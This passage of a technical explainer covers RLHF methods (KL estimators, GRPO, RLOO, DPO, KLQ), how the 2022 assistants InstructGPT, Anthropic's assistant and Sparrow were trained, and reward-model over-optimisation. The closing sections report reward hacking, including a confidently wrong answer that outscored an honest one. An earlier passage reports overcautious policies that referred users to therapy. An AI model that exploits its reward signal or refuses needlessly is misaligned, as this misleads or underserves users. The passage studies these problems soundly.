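REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is simpler still, as it compares each reply's reward with the average of the others and has no clipping. The best reply in the first group would get an advantage of 3 − 0.33 = 2.67. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are the same as these apart from a constant factor, so the two methods differ mainly in clipping and in how they treat the KL penalty. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, as PPO does, while GRPO usually makes it a separate term in the loss and estimates it with a different formula.

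### Estimating KL from samples

No one can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole replies, for the same reason that no one can compute Z, so the software estimates it from the tokens the policy sampled. The simple estimate is the log-ratio, ln π − ln π_ref. Its average over many samples approaches the KL divergence, but individual estimates are noisy, and they are negative whenever the sampled token was more likely under the reference model than under the policy.

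GRPO uses a low-variance alternative that John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described in a blog post:

u − 1 − ln u, where u = π_ref / π

The term −ln u is the plain log-ratio. Adding u − 1 does not change the expected value, because u − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples. It tends to offset the noise in the log-ratio, and the total is never negative. Schulman also described a squared estimate, ½(ln u)², which is slightly biased.

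The table shows all three applied to the choice between a sympathetic reply and a curt one, where the reference model gives each reply a probability of 0.5.

| Policy (sympathetic, curt) | Estimate | If the reply is sympathetic | If it is curt | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | Plain | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| | Low-variance | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
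| | Squared | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Plain | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| | Low-variance | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |
| | Squared | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |

When the policy is near the reference model, the low-variance estimate is about 36 times less noisy than the plain one. This benefit is gone by the time the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, because a rare reply with a large u produces a very large estimate.

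### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not necessarily give an accurate gradient, meaning the direction and size of the change that training should make. Changing the policy affects the average estimate both by changing how often each reply occurs and by changing the estimate for each reply, because the formula includes the policy's probability.

Changing the policy changes both which tokens are sampled and the value of the KL estimate for each token. An estimate in the reward captures only the first effect, because the algorithm treats rewards as fixed numbers. An estimate in the loss captures only the second, because the software cannot differentiate through the random choice of a token. For the plain log-ratio, the second effect averages to zero, so putting the log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the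 loss adds only noise. The low-variance estimate gives the wrong gradient in either place.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The table shows the results alongside the gradients for the policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient is how fast the penalty rises as the log odds of the sympathetic reply increase. A positive gradient means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

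| Estimate and placement | Gradient (correct value 0.198) | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| Plain, in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| Low-variance, in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| Low-variance, in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| Squared, in the loss | 0.198 | Not tested |

With the low-variance estimate in the reward, the gradient in this example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference policy. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw to the bias and noise of this version. Using the low-variance estimate in both places would give the correct gradient of 0.198, the sum of −0.202 and 0.400.

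GRPO's version, which puts the low-variance estimate in the loss, is stable because it has a different target. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that, for a single choice, its gradient is the forward-KL gradient, so the policy moves towards the forward-KL optimum. They regard this as a bug. As the previous section showed, forward KL does less to prevent gibberish.

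An early token in a reply affects which tokens follow, and so affects later KL penalties. PPO accounts for this because the advantage of an early token such as "Sorry" includes the penalties on the rest of the reply. A separate loss for each token leaves out this effect, even with the squared estimate.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small KL divergence, and GRPO's gradient gave much the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models began far apart, and GRPO's gradient reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

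Shah and colleagues found a larger effect in ordinary training. At β = 0.05, the plain estimate in the reward beat the low-variance estimate in the loss for both models. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Some of this gain may come from the penalty's strength rather than its direction. In the example above, GRPO's version is twice as strong at the same β, and in these experiments a weaker penalty generally gave better results. The rewards came from checking answers, so the tests do not show which version better protects a policy from a reward model's errors.

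Reusing a batch in training introduces a further error, because the samples then come from an older policy and their average no longer gives the current policy's KL divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that GRPO corrects for this in the reward part of its objective but not in the KL term, and they fix the KL term by multiplying the estimate by π / π_old. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that the squared estimate's gradient also becomes biased on old samples, though generally less than the others. It proposes reporting the low-variance value but training with the squared estimate's gradient.

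### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to solve the same penalised problem without sampling replies or training a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β · ln[ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β · ln Z

This means that every policy is the best policy for some reward, and that anyone with the two models can work out that reward, apart from the unknown Z. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two scores, so β · ln Z cancels. Substituting the rest into the loss gives

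loss = −ln σ( β · ln[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · ln[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

The three-reply example in the previous section shows the cancellation. At β = 1, the optimum raised the probability of "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" from 0.05 to 0.42 and that of "Sorry to hear that." from 0.25 to 0.29. The implied rewards are the logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability, 2.13 and 0.13. Both are lower than the original rewards of 3 and 1 by ln Z, or 0.87, so the difference between the two rewards is still 2.

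Training with DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning. DPO computes the probabilities of two recorded replies under two models and adjusts one of them. Huang and colleagues note that PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory and generates and scores text throughout the run.

The two approaches have the same optimum in theory, but only if the comparisons cover the replies that the policy might give. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often between replies written by other models, so it has the same basic problem as the offline methods of 2019. During training, its loss changes only with the gap between the log probabilities of the two replies in a pair. If training lowers the log probability of the chosen reply by 1 and that of the rejected reply by 3, the loss falls as much as if the chosen reply had gained 2 and the rejected one had stayed the same.

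Huang and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they trained DPO on the summarisation comparisons. The implied rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both generally fell, so the policy gave both less probability than the reference model did. The lost probability must have gone to other summaries, which nobody had judged. PPO would have sampled some of those summaries, scored them and penalised their distance from the reference model.

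They also found that the policy's implied reward predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. One explanation they suggest is that a reward model can change its score easily through its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At their β of 0.05, an implied gap of 1 point requires the log odds between two replies to shift by 20. β also has a different role in the two methods, since a reward model's loss does not contain it.

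Developers can reduce the coverage problem by sampling new pairs of responses from the current policy and having people or a model judge them. This provides some of the fresh data that PPO uses, but also brings back some of the work of generating and evaluating it.

### A return to action values

DPO reads a reward for a whole reply out of the policy's probabilities. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, do something similar for each token, which brings back the Q-values that Jaques and colleagues used in 2019. Their method, KLQ, defines

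Q(s, a) = β · ln[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + V(s)

where V(s) is a prediction of the reward to come, from a small extra output on the policy network. Training reduces the squared difference between this Q-value and an estimate of the reward that followed. The policy has no objective of its own. If a token turns out better than its Q-value, training can close the gap by raising V(s), the token's probability or both.

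In the PPO example, "Sorry" has a Q-value of 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.80, or 0.89. The one-step estimate of what followed is 1.10, so the error is 0.21, which equals PPO's one-step advantage for the same token. In practice, KLQ, like PPO, blends shorter and longer estimates, because the reward model's score arrives only at the end and one-step estimates would pass it back to earlier tokens slowly.

The definition also solves the problem of how to initialise the Q-function. A policy can start as a fluent language model, but a Q-function has no obvious equivalent. In KLQ the policy begins as the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and all tokens in a state begin with the same Q-value. Unlike the 2019 chatbots, KLQ learns from fresh replies, which can correct its overestimates.

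Brown and colleagues prove that exact KLQ updates would produce the same sequence of policies as a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty against the previous policy. That penalty's strength depends on how cautiously KLQ updates its estimates. Their experiments used no extra caution, so the strength was zero and the only explicit restraint was the penalty against the reference model.

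KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, where the model writes the final reply in a conversation from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. KLQ did so with settings that others had tuned for PPO. The policies had 1 billion parameters, and each run used 75,000 replies and took about five hours on four GPUs with either method.

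GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's replies on both tasks at every value of β tested. This evidence is thin because the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, each judged in both orders. The same prompts served for every β, so the repeated wins are not independent. With 32 prompts, one of two equally good methods would often have a win rate as high as 59%. The results show that an action-value method can match PPO on small models, but not yet that it is better. The offline methods of 2019 had not matched even the models they started from.

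### The methods side by side

| Method | Training data | Models in memory | Where the reference model enters | Restraint against the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fresh replies, scored | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Subtracted from each token's reward | Clipping |
| GRPO | Groups of fresh replies, scored | Policy, reference and reward models | Usually a separate term in the loss | Clipping |
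| RLOO | Groups of fresh replies, scored | Policy, reference and reward models | Subtracted from each reply's reward | None |
| DPO | Recorded pairs of replies | Policy and reference model | Inside the comparison loss | None |
| KLQ | Fresh replies, scored | Policy with a value output, reference and reward models | Inside the Q-value | None in the experiments |

The number of models only roughly indicates how much memory and time a method needs. PPO's policy and value model can share most of one network, and Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory when they trained their largest policy. GRPO and RLOO can replace the reward model with a program that checks answers, which uses almost no memory. All the methods except DPO have to generate new text throughout training, and for long replies this can take more time than the updates.

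## How were the assistants of 2022 trained?

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described an assistant that they had trained with a reward model, on-policy reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT came first, in March. Anthropic followed in April with an assistant that had no product name, and DeepMind in September with Sparrow, which answers questions in conversation. Google's chatbot LaMDA, described in January, also learned from human ratings, but without reinforcement learning.

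The InstructGPT paper is the closest thing to a detailed account of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. For example, trainers wrote whole conversations for the supervised stage, playing both the user and the assistant. InstructGPT itself was only partly a dialogue system. Chat made up 8.4% of the customer prompts in its reward-model data, while 45.6% were requests to write something, such as a story or an advertisement.

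| | LaMDA | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (parameters) | 137 billion | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Human judgements | Yes, no or maybe on separate qualities | Rankings of four to nine replies | Choice between two replies at each turn | Choice among two to five replies, and verdicts on written rules |
| Reinforcement learning | None | PPO | PPO | Advantage actor-critic |
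| Reference model | None | Model trained on demonstrations | Model trained to act as if it had a long prompt | Model trained on replies that raters liked |
| KL coefficient | None | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

### Ratings without reinforcement learning

Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about any topic they liked (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply counted as having a quality if at least three of them agreed that it did. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness. In another 8,000 conversations, some of them deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, crowdworkers checked the replies against a list of safety objectives.

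The team trained a single model both to write replies and to predict these ratings. In use, LaMDA generates several candidates, discards those with a low predicted safety rating and picks the one with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user has failed a driving test. The reply "OK." has predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, for a weighted total of 3.00. "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" has probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, for a total of 3.95, so LaMDA sends that reply. This is best-of-N sampling, much like the method Yi and colleagues used with their Alexa Prize data in 2019. The team also used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pre-training data, and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

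To make LaMDA more accurate, crowdworkers looked up its claims with a search tool and rewrote its replies, and the model learned to imitate both steps. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired Miró, whose career was almost over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model dropped the claim and mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

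Thoppilan and colleagues report that 92.3% of the finished LaMDA model's replies were sensible, and that known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. Its safety and factual support remained well below those of crowdworkers who had the same search tools. LaMDA's replies were more interesting than the crowdworkers' replies, but the crowdworkers had little incentive to be interesting.

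### Who gave the feedback?

OpenAI's contractors judged replies to prompts that came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. To train the first version, the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because GPT-3's users seldom phrased theirs as instructions. The contractors wrote example replies for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's replies to 33,000, usually with only one contractor ranking each set of replies. With only the prompt to go on, they had to guess what the customer had wanted.

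*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes whose preferences the training captured. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that this was the right group to represent everyone.

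At Anthropic, crowdworkers both chatted with the model and judged its replies. At each turn they saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data. Anthropic's researchers picked regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, reasoning that people who wrote well would also judge well, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers' choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues. The workers also did little fact-checking, and often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

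Anthropic collected two kinds of data. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with a task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to draw out harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the worse one. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

DeepMind also separated ordinary use from attempts to cause trouble, but gave its raters narrower questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe 23 rules for Sparrow, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not pretend to have a human identity". In adversarial probing, a rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, then reported whether Sparrow had done so. In the other task, raters picked the best of several ways to continue a conversation. The raters lived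 in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had university degrees. DeepMind trained Sparrow using 14,576 probing conversations and about 73,000 comparisons, a third of them from an earlier DeepMind question-answering system.

Raters agreed more when judging specific rules than when judging a general one. In a separate test, pairs of raters judged the same conversations against the specific harm rules and against a single general rule not to say anything harmful. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general rule still helped find gaps in the specific rules, as at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which raters probed it contained harms that no specific rule covered.

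### What did the reward consist of?

InstructGPT's reward was the score of one reward model minus the KL penalty. OpenAI's researchers used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because a 175-billion-parameter version was unstable in training and took a lot of compute to run. The rankings used to train the reward model put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation the researchers told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what they ultimately cared about.

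Anthropic also used one reward model, trained on both kinds of comparison. In each red-teaming pair, the less harmful reply counted as the better one. Before using these comparisons, Anthropic trained the model on others made from Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

Sparrow's reward had separate parts for preferences and rules:

reward = preference score + average rule score − length penalty − formatting penalty

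The rule scores came from a model that took a conversation and a rule in plain English as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed the rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could handle every rule. Glaese and colleagues rescaled the preference and rule scores before adding them because their ranges differed. They also added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison to train the preference model to give irrelevant replies lower scores.

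The rule model worked well with limited data. With 538 probing conversations, split between training and testing, it ranked a conversation with a breach above one without 85% of the time. A conventional classifier trained to detect any breach did so 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Collecting more data would have meant asking more people to provoke and read abusive text. The rules are also an early version of the written rubrics that developers now use as rewards.

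Raters could rarely check factual claims from memory. Sparrow could therefore write a search query, receive a passage of up to 500 characters from a web page and base its reply on that passage. Raters saw the passage beside the reply and judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. Their answers helped train the preference model. LaMDA had a similar search step, but it learned to search by copying crowdworkers.

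### How did the teams run the reinforcement learning?

OpenAI started from a model trained on its contractors' example replies, then trained it further with PPO on 256,000 replies to about 31,000 prompts. The starting model was also the reference model for the KL penalty.

Anthropic began with context distillation and used no example replies written by contractors. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The researchers recorded a language model's token probabilities with the prompt, then trained models to match them without it, using a KL divergence as the loss. They then ran PPO from the distilled model, with 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and 369,000 generated by a language model.

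The KL penalty in Anthropic's runs was almost negligible. The policy usually stayed within 100 nats of the reference model, so at β = 0.001 the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward, a difference that would barely affect which reply a person preferred. The researchers wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a distance of 100 nats would have reduced the reward by 2 points. Sparrow's coefficient of 0.2 applied to rescaled rewards, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

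DeepMind trained Sparrow with advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method that uses a value model as a baseline and has no clipping. Glaese and colleagues added the KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply. Training needed a policy, a value model, a reference model and three reward models, all derived from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. To fit all six into memory, the team froze the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, shared them among the models and trained only the top 16.

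Sparrow also generated many of its own training conversations through self-play. A conversation might begin with a question from a dataset, an exchange with a rater or a hostile question written by another language model. Sparrow then wrote the next turn as the user, the assistant or the author of a search query. If the turn was valid and scored well enough, it was added to the conversation, which could then be extended in the same way up to a limit of 12 turns. Sparrow therefore trained on follow-up questions as well as opening ones, although each reward covered only one turn.

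### What did human evaluators find?

OpenAI's contractors compared replies from many models with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the example replies. On this measure, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In direct comparisons between the 175-billion-parameter versions, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

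GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so the comparison mostly shows how much worse a large model performs when it does not treat a prompt as a request, not that the small model knew as much as the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

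OpenAI's researchers tested whether InstructGPT pleased only the contractors who had supplied its training data. People who had supplied none preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those contractors did. The researchers also trained reward models on four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% for the contractors used in training to 69.6% for the others. The people in both tests came from the same hiring platforms, however, so the results are weak evidence of how the wider public would judge the replies.

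InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. But it often accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It also hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their instruction to reward humility, which the reward model had learned too broadly.

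Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to two models and choose between their replies at every turn, then converted the results into chess-style Elo scores. A lead of 174 Elo points corresponds to one point of reward-model score, or a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply. Training with human feedback raised both helpfulness and harmlessness scores well above those of the distilled models.

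The crowdworkers also preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers, by 56% to 44%. Anthropic's researchers warned against reading much into this, because they considered many of the writers' prompts easy and unrealistic, and they found odd failures in their own longer tests. In one, the assistant said that five is greater than seven, gave a muddled explanation when challenged, and finally called five the smaller number.

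Raters compared Sparrow with two baseline versions of Chinchilla that had a prompt but no further training, one that always searched the web and one that never did. They chose Sparrow's replies more often than those of either baseline. When they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. They judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported by the passage shown.

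An answer can be supported by a web page and still be false. Glaese and colleagues checked the facts themselves in 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers as true or mostly true. They noted that wrong answers were easy to find by looking for them. Evidence may also have made some rules harder to keep. For example, training did not make Sparrow better at avoiding medical advice or stereotypes. The team thought this was partly because Sparrow could find convincing pages to support such answers, and partly because the team had limited how much data it collected on sensitive rules, to protect the raters.

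### How much did reinforcement learning add?

All three teams found that their finished systems beat the models they had started from, but this alone does not show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. In about 73% of comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on example replies. But InstructGPT had also learned from human rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts. The other model never used these rankings, so some of the gain may have come from the extra human judgements rather than from reinforcement learning.

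Sparrow allows a fairer comparison, because DeepMind also used the judgements for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model imitated the replies that raters had preferred and good replies from conversations in which no rule was broken. The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported by their evidence. "Best of eight" is best-of-N sampling with eight candidates.

| System | Plausible and supported |
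|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt, always searching | 61% |
| Chinchilla with a prompt, best of eight | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one reply | 57% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of two | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of eight | 78% |

With eight candidates, reinforcement learning led supervised fine-tuning by only two points, well within the margin of error. Choosing among candidates made a larger difference. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-eight still gave the best overall balance between preferred replies and resistance to probing. Reinforcement learning also has the practical advantage of moving the extra computation into training, while generating eight candidates adds computation to every reply. On this evidence, LaMDA's approach was a reasonable alternative to reinforcement learning, particularly for factual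 answers.

### The tension between helpful and harmless

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous, since the most helpful reply may be the most harmful. Anthropic's researchers found that a reward model trained for only one of these aims did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. Training on a mixture gave good results on both, especially for large models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest.

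The policies were harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure, so they might have referred a user who failed a driving test to a therapist.

Anthropic's data collection helps to explain this. A flat refusal is an easy way to score well on a harmful request, while being helpful takes a different skill for every task. Workers in the red-teaming conversations had also chosen the worse reply at each turn, which moved the conversations towards harmful text. The reward model's training data therefore had plenty of examples of what to avoid but few of handling a dangerous request well, such as by explaining the problem and trying to change the person's mind. The researchers called an assistant that could do this a "hostage negotiator". They reduced the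 problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised other teams to have workers choose the best reply even when red-teaming.

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred a model trained only to be helpful to one trained for both aims, but the purely helpful model was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found the same pattern when they trained a policy on preferences alone. Raters liked its replies much more than those of the prompted Chinchilla, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores and hostile prompts to training gave the lowest rate of rule violations, and raters still preferred the resulting model to Chinchilla.

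OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put the user's request first and left the handling of harmful requests for later, so the model usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were similarly toxic, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

These rewards scored one reply at a time, so they could do little to reduce social bias. An assistant that hardly ever mentions women scientists is biased, but no rating of a single reply would reveal this, because each answer about a famous male scientist is harmless on its own. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. The gender associations in Anthropic's assistant closely followed those of the underlying language model. In Sparrow, reinforcement learning made some biases worse. On questions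 that gave too little information to answer, its bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always choosing them. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often.

### Retraining every week

As a policy improves, it writes replies better than most of those in the reward model's training data. Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers compare replies from its latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. It repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended working in batches like this after their continuous system let poor labels through.

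Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which would have made the new comparisons less informative. To keep some variety, the researchers deployed several versions at once, from different weeks and points in training. The comparisons still became harder to judge. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on data from the original model and 67% on data from the weekly policies.

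Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants from the weekly cycle, but those assistants had also trained on more data and with better settings. Anthropic's researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies, each based on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One used only comparisons of the original model's replies, while the other used equal shares from the original model, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy based on the mixture. This is good evidence that collecting judgements on better replies helps, though it does not isolate the effect of the weekly policies. The researchers also thought the quality of the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

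Even with weekly updates, the reward model predicted larger gains than crowdworkers reported. Much of the gap arose because in training the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while in the tests the two competing models had written all the earlier replies.

### Did the training damage other skills?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in return for better behaviour. With PPO alone, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage, translating French and choosing the right ending for a short text. OpenAI's researchers reduced the damage by mixing GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning:

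J(π) = E[ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] + w · E[ ln π(x) ]

The last term is the average log probability that the policy gives to text x from GPT-3's training data, with a weight w of 27.8. For every reply the policy generated, it also trained on eight pieces of this text. The extra term reversed most of the drop in scores, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on the test of endings. Contractors liked the replies about as much as before.

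A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two reading comprehension tests. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. One likely reason is that the KL penalty measures only how the policy's replies to the training prompts have changed, so the policy could still lose skills that involve other kinds of text.

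Anthropic used no such mixture and reported that its small models lost ability on a range of standard tests. Its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after training when the test gave no worked examples, and about as well when it did. Large models specialised in Python also improved at programming, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. A prompt with a few coding examples helped slightly more than the feedback training did.

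These results do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic's set included only one of the tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell most, the one about choosing endings. Most of Anthropic's tests were also multiple choice, and training a model to follow instructions may raise its scores on such tests without adding to its knowledge. Training InstructGPT using PPO with the mixed-in text took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

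### What carried over from the 2019 chatbots?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* names the work of Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues as its template, and lists the 2019 dialogue papers by Jaques, Yi and Hancock and their colleagues among the influences on that line of research. The clearest influence of Jaques and colleagues is the KL penalty against a frozen copy of the starting model, which all three assistants used. In 2019 the starting model was a chatbot trained on film dialogue and Reddit, so the penalty mainly protected fluency. By 2022 it was a model that already behaved like an assistant, so the penalty also preserved some of that behaviour.

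The source of the reward changed more. Jaques and colleagues counted laughter, sentiment and message length, which users produced without being asked. The 2022 teams paid people to compare replies or judge them against rules. This was slower and more expensive, but it let raters consider whether an answer was accurate or harmful, which a user's next message may not reveal. LaMDA's developers trained for replies that people found interesting, and explicitly distinguished this from getting users to keep talking.

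In 2022, on-policy training replaced the offline Q-learning of 2019, which tended to overrate replies missing from its recorded data. The policies wrote hundreds of thousands of new replies, and a reward model scored each one. Anthropic also brought people back in a weekly cycle to judge what the policy had learned to write.

Raters in the 2019 and 2020 studies preferred the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, whereas raters in 2022 preferred the assistants after it. No experiment shows which change was responsible. The new systems were trained with explicit comparisons and fresh replies, but they also had hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the main chatbot of 2020.

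## What happens when the reward model is optimised too hard?

If a policy trains against a fixed reward model for long enough, it starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and the score keeps rising while the replies stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The 2019 chatbot that asked a question in every turn and the summarisation model that copied whole sentences were early examples.

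Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish several causes of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The simplest is random error. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and the two have equal variance. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then typically only 1 point better than average, and error accounts for the other point. Choosing replies by score therefore still improves quality, but by less than the score increases. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise, for example because the highest-scoring replies are unlike anything the raters judged.

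### Checking one reward model with another

Anthropic's researchers tested for over-optimisation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* without collecting new judgements. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the replies with both. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average. The policies had apparently begun to exploit errors in that model that the other did not share.

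The researchers ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

This test cannot detect errors that both reward models share, and they may well share some when both learn from the same crowdworkers. In an example written by the researchers, the assistant gives two replies to a question about American elections. In the first, it honestly says it doesn't know the answer. In the second, it confidently explains the Electoral College but gets facts wrong, such as giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's reward models scored the second reply much higher.

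### Why does reward rise with the square root of KL?

For much of training, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers' explanation is that the reward changes in proportion to a small change in the policy, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that change. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model, so it barely rises at first. The reward need not be at a maximum there, because nothing has yet optimised the policy for it.

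KL divergence from the reference model can grow faster than expected reward. If a sympathetic reply has a reward of 1, a curt one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, raising the probability of the sympathetic reply to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the expected reward and results in a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 0.7 doubles the gain in reward, but the divergence is 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

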